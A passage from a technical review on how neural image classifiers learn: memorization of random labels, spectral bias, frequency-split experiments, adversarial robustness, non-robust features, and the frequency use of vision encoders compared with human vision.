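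Zhang and colleagues had found that regularizers at their usual strength seldom prevent memorization. Arpit and colleagues varied the strength of several regularizers, including dropout (rates from 0 to 0.9) and weight decay (0 to 1). For each setting, they trained one CIFAR-10 network on random labels and another on the true labels. Dropout was the most effective single method, and it worked even better when combined with adversarial training. At suitable strengths, dropout greatly reduced the number of random labels the network fitted, with little or no loss of validation accuracy on real labels. Because training stopped after a limited time, this is evidence that regularization slows memorization, but it doesn't show that regularization makes memorization impossible.

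Another measurement connects memorization with adversarial examples. The researchers called an image critical if a search could find a differently classified image within 0.3 brightness levels per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 255. The attacks described earlier could change each pixel by up to about eight levels. The share of critical images grew during training, was higher for networks trained on noise, and rose steeply when a network had learned the real pattern and began fitting the wrong labels. Fitting noise apparently forces the decision boundary to pass very close to many images. But ordinary networks, which are not made to fit noise, are also vulnerable to adversarial examples.

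### Ten sine waves

The claim that networks learn simple patterns first explains little without a measure of simplicity. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2019) proposed function frequency, meaning how quickly a network's output changes as its input changes. Networks in training tend to fit the slowly varying parts of a target function first, which is called spectral bias.

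Their main test used a single input between 0 and 1 and a target made of ten sine waves, with 5, 10, 15, ..., 50 cycles over that interval. A ReLU network with six layers of 256 units learned the target from 200 evenly spaced points. Every 100 steps, the researchers took the Fourier transform of the network's output and compared each wave's strength in the output with its strength in the target. They averaged ten runs, each with different starting positions for the waves.

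When all ten waves had the same amplitude, the network fitted them roughly in order from slowest to fastest. In a second version, the amplitudes rose from 0.1 for the slowest wave to 1 for the fastest. The network still fitted the slow waves first, although fitting the fastest wave would have reduced the average squared error by 0.5 and fitting the slowest by only 0.005 (half the amplitude squared in each case).

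In a related test, the researchers added random changes of a fixed total size to the parameters of trained networks, averaged over 100 such changes, and checked which waves remained. The fast waves deteriorated much sooner than the slow ones. Producing a fast wave seems to require many parameters to be finely adjusted to each other, so only a small part of the parameter space can produce one.

Rahaman and colleagues found the same order in networks trained to tell two MNIST digits apart. They added a wave to the labels that depended on the length of the image vector (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values). A slow wave lowered the network's best validation performance, but a fast wave hardly affected it, whatever its amplitude, because the network learned to tell the digits apart before it began to fit the wave.

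### Why gradient descent fits some patterns sooner

If the network's outputs depend linearly on its parameters, a short calculation gives the order in which it learns. Let r be the list of errors, output minus target, on the n training examples, and let the loss be half the sum of the squared errors. The matrix J contains the derivative of each output with respect to each parameter.

1. The gradient of the loss is Jᵀr, so a step of size η changes the parameters by −ηJᵀr.
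2. This changes the outputs, and therefore the errors, by −ηJJᵀr. The matrix K = JJᵀ is called the neural tangent kernel. Its entry for two examples states how far a training step on one of them moves the output for the other.
3. If J stays constant, the errors after the step are (I − ηK)r. Any list of errors is a sum of eigenvectors of K, patterns that K only multiplies by a number, the eigenvalue λₖ. Each step therefore multiplies the error along pattern k by 1 − ηλₖ, and t steps multiply it by (1 − ηλₖ)ᵗ.

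For two similar images, K might have 0.505 on the diagonal and 0.495 elsewhere, so a step on either image moves the other's output almost as far as its own. Both outputs rise together along the eigenvector (1, 1), which has eigenvalue 0.505 + 0.495 = 1. They move apart along (1, −1), which has eigenvalue 0.505 − 0.495 = 0.01. With a step size of 0.5, each step multiplies the error along (1, 1) by 0.5 and the error along (1, −1) by 0.995. After ten steps, about 0.1% of the initial error along (1, 1) remains, compared with 95% along (1, −1).

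Suppose both outputs start at 0. If both images have the label 1, their outputs reach 0.999 in ten steps. If the labels are 1 and −1, the outputs are 0.05 and −0.05 after ten steps, and fitting the labels equally well takes about 1,380 steps. A much larger step size would not help, because above 2 the error along (1, 1) would grow. Slowly varying functions give similar inputs similar outputs, so gradient descent fits them quickly. Random labels often differ between similar images, so gradient descent can still fit them, but slowly.

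For some models, we can calculate how the eigenvalues depend on frequency. *Mathematical analysis of one-layer neural network with fixed biases* (2026) treats a network with one input between 0 and 1. Its equations imply that the eigenvalue falls with the fourth power of the frequency, so a pattern with twice the frequency takes 16 times as long to learn.

### Where the linear account fails

The calculation assumes that K does not change during training. This holds for suitably scaled networks in the limit of infinite width, where each parameter barely moves. Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille (2026), in *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality*, study that limit for very deep networks with smooth activation functions. They prove that at one critical scale of the starting weights, the kernel becomes proportional to the correlation between the network's responses to two inputs, which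 fits the idea that similar inputs are learned together. In finite networks, corrections grow with the ratio of depth to width. These corrections allow K to change as the network develops new features, so its initial eigenvalues no longer determine the learning times.

Feature learning weakens the bias toward patterns with large eigenvalues, but the order of learning can stay the same. In *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025) approximated kernel eigenvalues for image datasets using only the variances of the images along their principal components. They then trained three-layer ReLU networks that develop features, each on one polynomial function of images from CIFAR-5m, a larger collection similar to CIFAR-10. The eigenvalues predicted the order of learning well, but the time needed grew as the inverse square root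 of the eigenvalue. By this rule, a pattern with eigenvalue 0.01 takes about ten times as long to learn as one with eigenvalue 1, compared with roughly 100 times as long in the linear account with small steps.

The bias also depends on the type of unit. According to *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026), piecewise-linear units such as ReLUs weaken the bias, because their kinks help the network represent functions that aren't smooth.

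The shape of the data also affects how easily a network learns high frequencies. Rahaman and colleagues placed a signal along a flower-shaped curve in the plane and gave the network the two coordinates of each point. When the flower had more petals, the network learned the high frequencies more easily. A function that changes slowly across the plane can still alternate quickly along a curve that winds in and out. If natural images lie on a similarly folded surface, a classifier may need a function that changes less quickly than the labels suggest. Belis, Bowles and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral methods*, still describe it as a hypothesis that spectral bias is the core principle behind the success of deep learning.

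### Function frequency and spatial frequency

Spectral bias concerns the frequency of a function over the space of possible images, not the spatial frequency of the detail inside one image. For four-pixel images, the function (x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄)/2 depends only on the finest possible stripes, which have the highest spatial frequency. Its function frequency is still low, because its output rises steadily from −1 to 1 as the image changes from (0, 1, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 1, 0). A function of average brightness alone, the lowest spatial frequency, can have a high function frequency. If it outputs +1 for brightness between 0 and 0.1, −1 between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on, its output changes sign nine times as the image goes from black to white.

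Function frequency is hard to measure in a real classifier because a full Fourier transform over the thousands of values in an image is infeasible. *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, 2021) used two substitutes. The first extends the MNIST test to ten classes by using a wave over the space of images to determine how much probability to move from an image's correct label to the other classes. CIFAR-10 networks fitted slow waves almost immediately and never fitted the fastest ones in 250 epochs. Wider networks fitted a given fast wave more readily, so at least in these experiments extra capacity weakened the bias.

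For the second measurement, the researchers gradually blended one test image into another and recorded how the network's output changed. During training on CIFAR-10, the output became smoother (lower in frequency) between images of the same class and more abrupt (higher in frequency) between images of different classes. This difference was larger in more accurate networks, whether the accuracy came from a better architecture, more data or better data augmentation. On ImageNet the difference also grew during training, but in some architectures the frequency rose within classes too, and a ResNet-50 had higher frequencies in classes with more varied images. Good classification therefore needs high function frequencies in some places, so it is too simple to associate low frequencies with generalization and high frequencies with memorization.

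Fridovich-Keil and colleagues also connected the two kinds of frequency by keeping the function frequency of the added wave constant while varying the spatial frequency of the image patterns along which it changed. The network fitted the wave most readily along patterns of low, but not zero, spatial frequency. They offer several possible reasons, including that natural images contain more low-frequency variation, which gives the network more closely spaced examples in those directions, and that convolution itself may favour some frequencies. The experiment does not separate these causes.

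Hacohen and Weinshall (2022) prove in *Principal Components Bias in Over-parameterized Linear Models* that a deep linear network with wide hidden layers learns faster along the data's highest-variance principal components, whatever the labels are. In natural images, principal components roughly correspond to waves of different spatial frequency, and the low-frequency ones have the most variance, so such a network should learn them first. If classes differ mainly along high-variance components, this bias also helps explain why networks fit true labels faster than random ones. The same bias appears in ordinary convolutional networks, mostly early in training. Different networks tend to learn the same images in the same order. Rescaling the data so that all components vary equally weakened this agreement but did not remove it, so something other than the variance of the images must also contribute.

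### From brightness to stripes

Learning low spatial frequencies first does not keep a network from relying on high ones in the end. The four-pixel world from the start of the report, where brightness matches the class nine times in ten and the faint stripes always do, makes this easy to calculate. Measure brightness b from its midpoint and scale both signals so that b is ±1. The stripes s are then ±0.1, since they vary a tenth as much. A linear classifier computes w₁b + w₂s, and gradient descent on half the average squared error starts from zero weights with a step size of 0.5:

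| Steps | Contribution of brightness, w₁ | Contribution of stripes, 0.1 × w₂ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.02 | 90% |
| 300 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 90% |
| 350 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 100% |
| 2,000 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 100% |

The classifier depends on brightness for the first 325 steps. Only the stripes can remove the error on images where brightness is misleading, so the weight on the stripes grows slowly until they determine every answer. By step 2,000 brightness has little effect, and an adversary who can change each pixel by 0.02 can reverse every answer by reversing the stripes. Stopping at step 300 would have given a less accurate classifier that used the feature a person would choose. The switch to the stripes depends on their being the better predictor. If brightness had predicted every label correctly, no error would have been left to move the classifier away from it.

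*Frequency Regularization* (Lu, 2025) reports that high-frequency detail also accumulates in a real network during training. Lu tracked the spatial frequencies of the first-layer filters in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Without regularization, the filters' high-frequency energy grew to about 5.5 times its starting value in 50 epochs. With strong weight decay, it grew to only 2.4 times, and test accuracy was 94.5%, compared with 92.0% without regularization. Lu interprets weight decay as a filter against high frequencies. But weight decay shrinks all weights, and the measure does not divide by the filters' total energy, so part of the difference may only reflect smaller weights. The network with weight decay did better on low-resolution images, as one would expect if it relied less on fine detail, but its accuracy fell faster when Lu added random noise to the pixels.

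## Splitting images into low and high frequencies

Researchers can't tell how much a trained network depends on each spatial frequency from the order in which it learned them, but they can measure this by removing some frequencies from the images. Jo and Bengio (2017) did this in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities* to find out how networks can classify new images so well when tiny perturbations can fool them. They suspected that training and test photographs share superficial statistics, which a network could use without learning anything general about the objects.

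Testing this requires changing the statistics of images while keeping their objects recognizable. Fourier filters can do this because power in natural photographs falls roughly with the square of frequency, so objects remain recognizable after most of the high frequencies are removed. Jo and Bengio made two filtered versions each of CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. A low-pass filter kept the lowest 37% of frequencies in CIFAR-10 and the lowest 6% in SVHN. A random filter deleted each frequency with a probability of 10%, removing the same frequencies from every image. They judged from examples that people could still recognize the objects, but did not measure human accuracy.

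They trained ResNets with 92 and 200 layers on each version and tested every network on all of them. The 200-layer network had these error rates on CIFAR-10:

| Training images | Unfiltered test images | Low-pass test images | Randomly filtered test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 5.2% | 23.4% | 11.3% |
| Low-pass | 6.4% | 7.1% | 17.1% |
| Randomly filtered | 6.5% | 34.2% | 5.9% |
| All three | 5.4% | 7.3% | 6.3% |

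The largest gap between two test sets was 28 percentage points, for the network trained on randomly filtered images. The largest gap was also 28 points with 92 layers. On SVHN, it was about 8 points at both depths.

Jo and Bengio conclude that networks tend to learn surface regularities instead of abstract concepts. The table supports a narrower claim, that ordinary training left the network dependent on fine detail that the task hardly requires. A network trained on low-pass images did almost as well on unfiltered ones as the ordinary network did. Training the same architecture on all three versions reduced the gap to 2 points, so the dependence came from the training images at least as much as from the network's capacity. Jo and Bengio doubt that the mixed training taught the network any concepts. They compare it to adversarial training, where robustness to one kind of change need not extend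 to another.

### Two assumptions and a corollary

Wang and colleagues use a similar split to connect high frequencies with random labels and adversarial examples. They take the Fourier transform of each colour channel of an image x and arrange the result with the constant part at the centre and higher frequencies farther out. The frequencies within a radius r of the centre give the low-frequency component x_l, and the rest give the high-frequency component x_h.

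The radius is measured in cycles per image, the number of times a wave repeats across the image. For a 32 by 32 image, x_l keeps about 5% of the frequencies at a radius of 4, 19% at 8, 43% at 12 and 78% at 16.

The argument rests on two assumptions. A1 is that people perceive only an image's low-frequency component, x_l, while a network detects both the low- and high-frequency components. A2 is that the model classifies at least one image x differently from its low-frequency component. It follows that the model cannot be both accurate and robust on that image if the adversary's budget ε is larger than d(x, x_l), the distance between the image and its low-frequency component. This holds for any measure of distance.

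The paper omits the proof, which is short. Suppose the model correctly labels x as y. By A1, a person would see the same object in x_l and also label it y. By A2, the model gives x_l a different label, which is therefore wrong. Since ε is larger than d(x, x_l), the adversary may replace x with x_l, so the model is not robust on x.

The corollary shows only that the model isn't robust on x, which is weaker than a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. The adversary may leave the image unchanged, so any model that is robust on x is also accurate on x. The corollary doesn't apply to a model that ignores x_h entirely, and the proof doesn't limit how accurate such a model could be.

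The required budget can also be large. For example, a picture 32 pixels wide might have brightness 0.2 in its left half and 0.8 in its right half. It is the sum of its average brightness, 0.5, and eight waves with 1, 3, 5, …, 15 cycles per image. At the pixels beside the edge, each wave contributes an eighth of the 0.3 difference from the average. A split at r = 12 removes the two finest waves and changes these pixels by 2/8 × 0.3 = 0.075. A split at r = 4 removes six waves and changes them by 0.225. The usual budget for CIFAR-10 attacks is about 0.03 per pixel, so the corollary does not apply to this picture at that budget, and photographs contain many sharp edges. Yet a PGD attack with that budget reduced the accuracy of Wang and colleagues' own network to 0.3%. Something other than the corollary must explain most of this vulnerability.

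It does apply to the four-pixel image with faint stripes. The image's low-frequency component is plain grey and lies 0.01 from the original, within the budget of 0.02.

As evidence for their assumptions, Wang and colleagues show eight CIFAR-10 test images split at r = 12. A ResNet-18 classified each original and its high-frequency component correctly but misclassified the low-frequency component, which looks almost identical to the original. One such image is enough to satisfy A2, but the researchers selected these eight and don't report how common such cases are. They found far fewer such cases when they split images by singular value decomposition, a standard way to remove noise, and took this as a sign that the network was using more than random noise.

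### True and shuffled labels

Zhang and colleagues left open why a network that can memorize every label learns general patterns at all. Wang and colleagues proposed that a network trained on true labels learns low frequencies first and later adds high ones to raise its training accuracy. Shuffling the labels destroys the link between low frequencies and classes, so the network would then treat low and high frequencies equally.

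They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs with true labels and for 300 epochs with shuffled labels, because the network needed longer to reach a similar training accuracy with shuffled labels. Throughout training, they tested the networks on low-frequency versions of the training images. After a single epoch, the network trained with true labels classified about 40% of the images correctly at r = 4, while the one trained with shuffled labels learned almost nothing that helped it classify these images.

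Wang and colleagues suggest that low-frequency patterns reduce the loss fastest because they predict the label for many images at once. People took and labelled the photographs, so the labels correspond to what people can see. The variance of the images could also make networks learn low-frequency patterns first, as Hacohen and Weinshall proved for linear networks. This experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

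The result for shuffled labels is also ambiguous. Arpit and colleagues had found that a network that fits noise has decision boundaries very close to many training images, so almost any sizeable change to an image could alter its answer, and removing most of the frequencies is a very large change. To show that the network had no preference between the components, the researchers would need to compare the effect of removing frequencies with that of an equally large change of another kind.

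A neural network can memorize image labels without using high frequencies. The small network that Zhang and colleagues constructed can fit any labels as long as no two images are identical, and different photographs nearly always still differ when only their low frequencies are kept.

### Training on one component

To test how well each component generalizes, Wang and colleagues trained networks on only the low-frequency or only the high-frequency components of CIFAR-10 images. They then tested all of the networks on the original, unfiltered test images:

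| Radius r | Low-frequency training: training accuracy | Low-frequency training: test accuracy | High-frequency training: training accuracy | High-frequency training: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96.7% | 61.7% | 98.9% | 20.0% |
| 8 | 97.9% | 71.5% | 97.7% | 9.2% |
| 12 | 97.9% | 75.2% | 98.0% | 10.0% |
| 16 | 98.4% | 77.1% | 93.8% | 12.8% |

When r was 8 or more, networks trained on high frequencies did about as well as guessing. Wang and colleagues conclude that low frequencies are much more "generalizable". But these figures don't show that high frequencies are useless for classification, because the networks were tested on a different kind of image from the ones they were trained on. Their training images had no smooth bright or dark areas, so training didn't teach them to ignore such areas, and the unfiltered test images were full of them. The researchers had also rescaled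 the filtered images to the normal range of pixel values, which made the fine detail much stronger in training than in the test. The change was milder for the networks trained on low frequencies, since an original image looks like its low-frequency component with some faint detail added.

A fairer test applies the same filter to the training and test images. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues did this with ImageNet in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019). They removed so many low frequencies that the remaining detail was almost invisible without rescaling the pixels, yet networks still exceeded 50% accuracy. High frequencies alone evidently carry much information about the class, and that information generalizes to new images. Yin and colleagues think these patterns may be related to the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues describe.

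Low frequencies carry even more useful information than high ones. Networks exceeded 30% accuracy on photographs filtered down to blobs of colour, and removing low frequencies reduced accuracy much faster than removing high ones. With a milder filter that kept only the lowest 4% of frequencies, a ResNet-50 reached 70.8%, compared with 76.2% on full images. Both components therefore contain much of what a network needs, so high accuracy on ordinary photographs doesn't show which of them it uses.

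High frequencies also carry information that a classifier shouldn't learn, such as which dataset an image came from. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) trained models to tell images from several large datasets apart. A model given only the high frequencies of greyscale images identified the correct dataset 79.2% of the time, close to the accuracy on unfiltered images. If one class in a training set came mostly from one of these datasets, a network could use this signal as a spurious feature.

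### Batch normalization, Mixup and smoother kernels

Wang and colleagues also examined whether popular training methods make networks use more high-frequency detail. Mixup trains a network on weighted averages of two images, with the labels averaged in the same proportion. Networks trained this way had about the same test accuracy as ordinarily trained ones but classified high-frequency components much better. The researchers point out that nothing in the method favours low frequencies.

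Batch normalization rescales each unit's values to a common mean and spread within every training batch. It made the network better at classifying both components. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because high-frequency signals are usually weaker, so a network without batch normalization is slow to learn them, and rescaling removes this disadvantage. In the four-pixel world, the classifier relied on brightness for 325 steps because the stripes varied only a tenth as much. If both signals had the same size, the stripes would contribute more than brightness from the first step (0.5 compared with 0.4). Real batch normalization acts on units inside the network, which may mix the two signals, so the effect would be less clear-cut.

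To test the idea, the researchers trained networks on low-frequency components alone, which contain no weak high-frequency signals for batch normalization to strengthen. Batch normalization did not always improve accuracy in these networks, and it helped less at smaller radii. This fits their explanation, although a smaller radius also makes the task harder.

The tendency to use high frequencies also depended on the architecture. Among LeNet, AlexNet, VGG and ResNet, ResNet had the best test accuracy and a weaker tendency than the others. One would expect the opposite if capacity alone led networks to learn detail that people can't see.

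In their last experiment, Wang and colleagues tried to reduce a network's sensitivity to high frequencies directly. Convolving an image with a kernel multiplies the strength of each wave in the image by the kernel's response to that frequency. A kernel whose neighbouring weights are similar responds weakly to high-frequency waves. The first-layer kernels of an adversarially trained network looked smoother than those of an ordinary one, so they smoothed the ordinary kernels by hand. They added ρ times the sum of its eight neighbours to each weight, where ρ is a chosen number, and duplicated the border values at the edges. In one dimension with ρ = 1, the kernel (1, −1, 1), which responds most strongly to alternating stripes, becomes (1, 1, 1), which responds most strongly to uniform areas.

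They did not retrain the networks afterwards. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 changed as follows:

| Network | Clean images | FGSM, budget 0.03 | PGD, budget 0.03 | PGD, budget 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.6% | 10.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Ordinary, ρ = 0.25 | 74.3% | 16.0% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Ordinary, ρ = 1 | 63.1% | 17.1% | 8.6% | 7.8% |
| Adversarially trained | 70.7% | 43.5% | 40.3% | 3.8% |
| Adversarially trained, ρ = 1 | 63.8% | 35.6% | 33.7% | 13.1% |

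Smoothing the ordinary network's kernels lowered its accuracy on clean images by 22.5 points and raised its accuracy under the weaker PGD attack by 8.3 points, to 8.6%. The smoothed network is still hardly robust, since a classifier that gave the same answer for every image would score 10% under any attack. Adversarial training reached 40.3%, with higher clean accuracy than smoothing. As the researchers acknowledge, smooth kernels are not enough to make a network robust, though robust networks may well have them. Some of the clean accuracy was probably lost because the later layers had learned to work with the original kernels, not because smoothing removed information.

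### What current vision encoders keep

CIFAR-10 networks are small by current standards. Many systems now rely on large pretrained vision encoders such as CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, and DINOv2, which learned from images without captions or labels. Both are vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and represent each patch by a list of numbers called a token.

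In *Beyond Compression*, Kitessa and Zhao (2026) tested how well each frequency band can be read from the layers of these encoders. For 10,000 images, they calculated the share of energy in 12 bands, then fitted linear models to predict these shares from a layer's values. The correlation between predicted and true shares averaged 0.26 to 0.42 just after the image entered the network, 0.71 to 0.76 in the middle layers and 0.52 to 0.63 near the end. Predictions improved in the middle layers for every band, including the highest. CLIP's final step, which maps image features into a space shared with text, lost no more information than a random compression of the same size would. In DINOv2, the single token that summarizes the image lost information in every band, with the largest losses at low to middle frequencies.

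A current encoder therefore keeps some information about fine detail. But the energy in a band only measures how much detail of that fineness a picture contains, not what the detail depicts. Although a linear model can recover this number, the encoder might not use it to recognize anything.

In *HAFI-VLM*, Cui, Su and colleagues (2026) measured the spectrum of the features themselves by arranging each layer's patch tokens in a grid and calculating how quickly the values changed from patch to patch. CLIP, DINOv2 and a transformer trained on labelled images each had a distinctive profile across their layers. Each model's profile stayed nearly the same on six benchmarks whose images had quite different spectra, and fine-tuning CLIP-style encoders on questions about text in photographs barely changed their profiles.

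They argue that the problem is an encoder that treats an image identically whatever the question, "not a universal lack of high-frequency information". They added modules that select low, middle or high frequencies according to the question. With these modules, the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5 answered 68.5% of the text questions correctly, compared with 64.3% after ordinary fine-tuning under the same settings. A newer model, Qwen2.5-VL, gained only one percentage point. These gains may not come from frequency selection alone, because the modules also gave the models more parameters. High frequencies in the grid of tokens are also not the finest detail in the image, because the grid cannot show variation finer than a patch.

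### The frequencies that people use

Assumption A1 was that people perceive only the low-frequency component. In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023), Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues measured which frequencies people and networks depend on to recognize objects. They added noise to greyscale ImageNet photographs in one frequency band at a time, each one octave wide (a doubling of frequency). If weak noise in a band ruins recognition, the observer must depend on that band. Fourteen people and 76 networks sorted the images into 16 categories such as bear, boat and chair. For each band, the researchers found the noise level that reduced accuracy to 50%, then fitted a bell-shaped curve to the results.

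The human curve was one octave wide and peaked at roughly 28 to 56 cycles per image. People had used the same narrow band for letters and striped patterns in earlier experiments. The networks' curves were 2.3 to 6 octaves wide, so noise above and below the human band disrupted the networks but not people. Networks with narrower bands classified more by shape than by texture, and bandwidth alone accounted for 29% of the variation between networks in this preference. But adversarial training widened the networks' bands further.

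These findings make A1 doubtful as a statement about spatial frequency. A CIFAR-10 image is 32 pixels wide and can hold at most 16 cycles across. The high-frequency component at r = 12 begins at 12 cycles per image, which is coarser than the band that people relied on most in the larger photographs. If people barely notice this component in CIFAR-10, low contrast and small size are more likely reasons than frequency. Subramanian and colleagues caution that adding noise to a frequency band and filtering the band out give different results in people.

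They also suggest that a narrower band might make networks more robust to adversarial examples. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*. They first examined networks that earlier work had trained to imitate activity in the human visual cortex. Across these networks and their controls, reliance on the human band correlated almost perfectly with robustness (rank correlation 0.98). The researchers then steered new networks towards the human band by scrambling the positions of all other waves in 30% or 50% of the training images. These networks came to rely more on that band but became less robust. Steering networks towards low frequencies made them only modestly more robust. The frequency preference of the brain-like networks is therefore probably a by-product of whatever makes them robust.

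Matching the input to human vision works better when the goal is to make networks err on the same images as people. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) blurred test images before showing them to a large CLIP model, which they did not retrain. They measured error consistency, or agreement about which images are hard, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Blurring raised the model's error consistency with people from 0.28 to 0.37, compared with an average of 0.43 between two people. When shape and texture conflicted, the share of the model's decisions that followed shape rose from 60% to 96%, the same as for people. Accuracy on distorted images fell from 78% to the human level of 72%.

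The best blur was close to the filtering that human vision applies when an image appears for 200 milliseconds, as it did in the human tests. Wolff and colleagues take this as the explanation. Blurring destroys texture, so part of the change in shape preference is almost automatic. Error consistency is more informative, though it also tends to be higher when the model and the person have similar accuracy. Still, a model with the same weights went from often classifying by texture to almost never doing so once the fine detail was gone, so its earlier preference did not mean that it had failed to learn shapes.

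Vision-language models still differed from people in 2026 when an image's low and high frequencies came from different objects. Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, combined the low frequencies of one object with the high frequencies of another and asked which object the image showed. When people named one of the two, they chose the low-frequency object 79.5% of the time. No model chose it more than 61.0% of the time, and Google's Gemma 4 models favoured the high-frequency object. The preference changed little with model size in the two families the researchers compared, which ranged from about 1 billion to 38 billion parameters.

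The result for humans depends on where the images are split and how large they appear. The cut-off here was 15% of the highest frequency, or about 34 cycles per image, which is inside the frequency band that Subramanian and colleagues found people use. A different cut-off could have produced a much weaker human preference.

Gavrikov and colleagues then tried to change the models' choices. Prompts asking for the coarse or the fine object had a limited effect. Even the best ones they found led four models to pick the requested object only 48% to 68% of the time. Next they trained a few extra tokens to accompany the image through the encoder, leaving the model's weights unchanged. With one set of tokens, InternVL3.5-8B chose the low-frequency object in 98.8% of cases, and with another set it chose the high-frequency object in 98.7%. The test objects came from classes that were not used to train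 the tokens. The model could evidently recognize objects from either component, so its mild default preference for low frequencies was not due to an inability to recognize objects from high ones.

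## Training on adversarial perturbations alone

Filtering images by frequency requires choosing a cut-off, and the signals a network uses may not fit into any one frequency band. Ilyas and colleagues instead used a trained network to find these signals. They gave each training image a small adversarial perturbation towards some class, labelled the image with that class, and trained a new network on the results. Most of these images looked mislabelled to a person, but the new network still classified many ordinary test images correctly.

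### Useful and robustly useful features

Ilyas and colleagues use two thresholds to make the distinction between robust and non-robust features exact. With labels y = ±1, a feature f is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if

average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ.

Let Δ(x) be the set of perturbations δ that an adversary may add to the image x. The feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if

average of [ minimum over δ in Δ(x) of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ.

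A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition for some ρ well above zero but fails the second for every γ ≥ 0.

A classifier in this framework multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and predicts the sign of the sum. In the simplest case, the loss is the average of −y times this sum, where y is the correct label. Raising a feature's weight by a small amount then lowers the loss by that amount times the feature's usefulness, regardless of its robustness. However, Hermann and colleagues found that in real training, networks also rely more on features that are easy to extract.

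For a feature that is a weighted sum of pixels, Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, gives a simple formula. Suppose the weights are a, the weighted sum has standard deviation s over the data, and the adversary may move an image by a distance of up to ε. (Distance here is the square root of the sum of squared changes to all pixel values.) Then

robust usefulness = usefulness − ε · ‖a‖ / s,

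where ‖a‖ is the length of the list of weights, measured in the same way. An adversary can easily reverse a sum that varies little from image to image.

Goh applied the formula to the main patterns of variation in CIFAR-10 pictures of frogs and trucks. High-frequency patterns were both less useful and less robust than low-frequency ones. No single pattern was clearly useful and non-robust, but Goh could make such a feature by adding many weak patterns together. For example, 100 features with independent noise and a usefulness of 0.1 each add up to one with a usefulness of 0.71.

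### Two Gaussian classes

Ilyas and colleagues also analyze a problem that can be solved exactly. The two classes follow Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions with the same spread, described by the covariance matrix Σ, but opposite means, μ for class +1 and −μ for class −1. For an input x, the best classifier outputs the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ. When the coordinates of x vary independently within each class, this classifier weights each coordinate by its mean in class +1 divided by its variance.

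Suppose there are two inputs, with means 1 and 0.03 and variances 1 and 0.0001. Each weight is the mean divided by the variance, so the weights are 1/1 = 1 and 0.03/0.0001 = 300. At the mean of class +1, the score is 1 × 1 + 300 × 0.03 = 10. Lowering the second input by 0.06, to −0.03, changes the score to 1 × 1 − 300 × 0.03 = −8, and the classifier gives the wrong answer.

The second input is nevertheless the better predictor, since it alone would give 99.9% accuracy, compared with 84% for the first. When both are rescaled to variance one, the first input has a usefulness of 0.71 and the second 0.95. An adversary with a budget of 0.06 reduces these to 0.66 and −0.95. The researchers attribute the vulnerability to a mismatch between two measures of distance. The budget allows a change of 0.06 in any direction, but the effect on the classifier depends on how large the change is relative to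 the spread of the data, and 0.06 is six standard deviations of the second input.

In this model, adversarial training learns the correct means but overestimates the variances, because the adversary raises the loss by pushing examples away from the mean of their class. For perturbations of typical size 0.06, the researchers' formula implies that the adversary multiplies deviations in the second input by 7 and hardly changes the first. The learned variance of the second input rises 49-fold to 0.0049, and that input's weight falls from 300 to about 6. The resulting classifier is right 88% of the time on ordinary data and 79% under attack, compared with 99.9% and 0.6% for the original rule.

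Robustness does not always reduce accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues describe another simple dataset on which some classifier is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, yet ordinary training finds an accurate one that is not robust. Results on toy problems also may not hold for real images. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) reports that a linear classifier on Gaussian data can reach perfect test accuracy even after an arbitrarily strong adversary has perturbed its training data, which does not happen with CIFAR-10 images.

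### The robustified training set

Nobody can list the features of real photographs, so Ilyas and colleagues used trained networks to select them. Their first experiment tried to remove non-robust features from CIFAR-10:

1. Train a ResNet-50 adversarially. Its last layer before the output turns each image x into a list of numbers, g(x), which are the features it uses to choose a class.
2. For each training image x with label y, pick another training image at random as a starting point.
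3. Adjust the pixels of the starting image in 1,000 gradient steps, so that its list of numbers comes as close as possible to g(x).
4. Store the adjusted image with the label y.

The starting image has no connection to y, so features that the adversarially trained network ignores should not predict the label in the new dataset. As a control, the researchers repeated the procedure with an ordinarily trained network in step 1. They then trained new networks in the ordinary way on each dataset and tested them on the original test images:

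| Training | Clean images | Attack, distance 0.25 | Attack, distance 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, control images | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, robustified images | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

A distance of 0.5, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each pixel value by about 0.009, or a little over two of the 255 brightness levels. Changing only the training images raised accuracy under the weaker attack from 4.5% to 48.2%. Part of the remaining gap to adversarial training comes from the difference between robustified and ordinary images. Under the weaker attack, accuracy was 77% on the robustified training images, 62% on new robustified images and 48% on ordinary test images.

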